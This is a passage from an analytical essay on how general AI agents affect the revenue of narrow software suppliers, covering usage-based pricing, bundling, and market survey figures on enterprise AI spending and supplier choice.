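A narrow supplier can still lose most of its revenue when a general agent coordinates the use of its product. Suppose a company pays $100 a month for each of 100 employees to use a customer database. The company then buys a general agent to look up records for them, and keeps only 20 licenses for people who work in the database directly. It needs the database as much as before, but the supplier now earns $2,000 a month instead of $10,000. If the agent makes 80,000 lookups a month, the supplier can recover the missing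 $8,000 by charging 10 cents per lookup. It can probably impose that charge if moving the records elsewhere would be difficult.

Gartner forecasts that by 2030, up to $234 billion of spending on business applications will be exposed to agents that work across several systems (Davison, 2026, *AI threatens $234bn in enterprise application software spend*). That is about 20% of spending on subscription applications. Gartner expects general agent platforms to take some of this money, but also expects existing suppliers to replace some of their own older products.

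Salesforce is trying to make money from the work its AI agents do. Its AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in its latest quarter, up from 4 billion in an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Its revenue grew far more slowly. Many of the tasks may be tiny, but the company hasn't yet shown that it can earn as much from agents' work as from human users.

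### Bundles and suppliers' motives

General products can gain market share even if few buyers want generality. Suppose a law firm would pay $100 for a legal tool and $20 for a design tool, while an advertising agency would pay $20 for the legal tool and $100 for the design tool. A supplier that sells each tool for $100 earns $200. If it sells only a bundle of both for $120, each customer buys the bundle and the supplier earns $240, at almost no extra cost if the tools are software. Sales figures would show two customers for a general product, although each mainly wanted one part of it.

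Existing software companies have an advantage because they can add AI to products that customers already have. SaaStr reports that 22% of the increase in AI spending came from software budgets. More than half of that went to existing suppliers that converted customers' licenses into AI products, and the rest went to AI start-ups. Another 55% of the increase was new money, so most of the growth didn't come at the expense of other software. Existing suppliers also receive 91% of AI spending in IT departments and 68% in human resources. Many of their products are fairly narrow, so bundling can also protect narrow products from general agents.

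Microsoft may also benefit from bundling, since many companies already pay for its office software. Plumb reports that 70% of the surveyed companies build agents with its tools, more than with any other supplier's. But bundling can't fully explain which suppliers companies favor, because Anthropic leads among those they are considering next and has no comparable office software. Asked for their main reason for choosing a tool, 29% of companies said flexibility and 17% said security and permissions. Dependence on one supplier was the biggest concern for 23%. These answers don't suggest strong demand for one general system that does everything.

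AI labs have their own reasons to sell general agents. Engineering's share of AI spending has slipped from its summer peak, and Kharazian found that the average price of a token fell 21% in a month, so a lab that depends on programmers needs customers in other departments. Free plugins make sense because labs charge for use of the model. A legal plugin that costs little to write pays for itself if it persuades a few hundred lawyers to run long tasks every day, even if there was no demand for an agent that handles both legal work and marketing.

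An AI lab could find out how much its customers value breadth by charging for each plugin separately. If most law firms bought only the legal plugin, they would be using a general agent as a narrow product.
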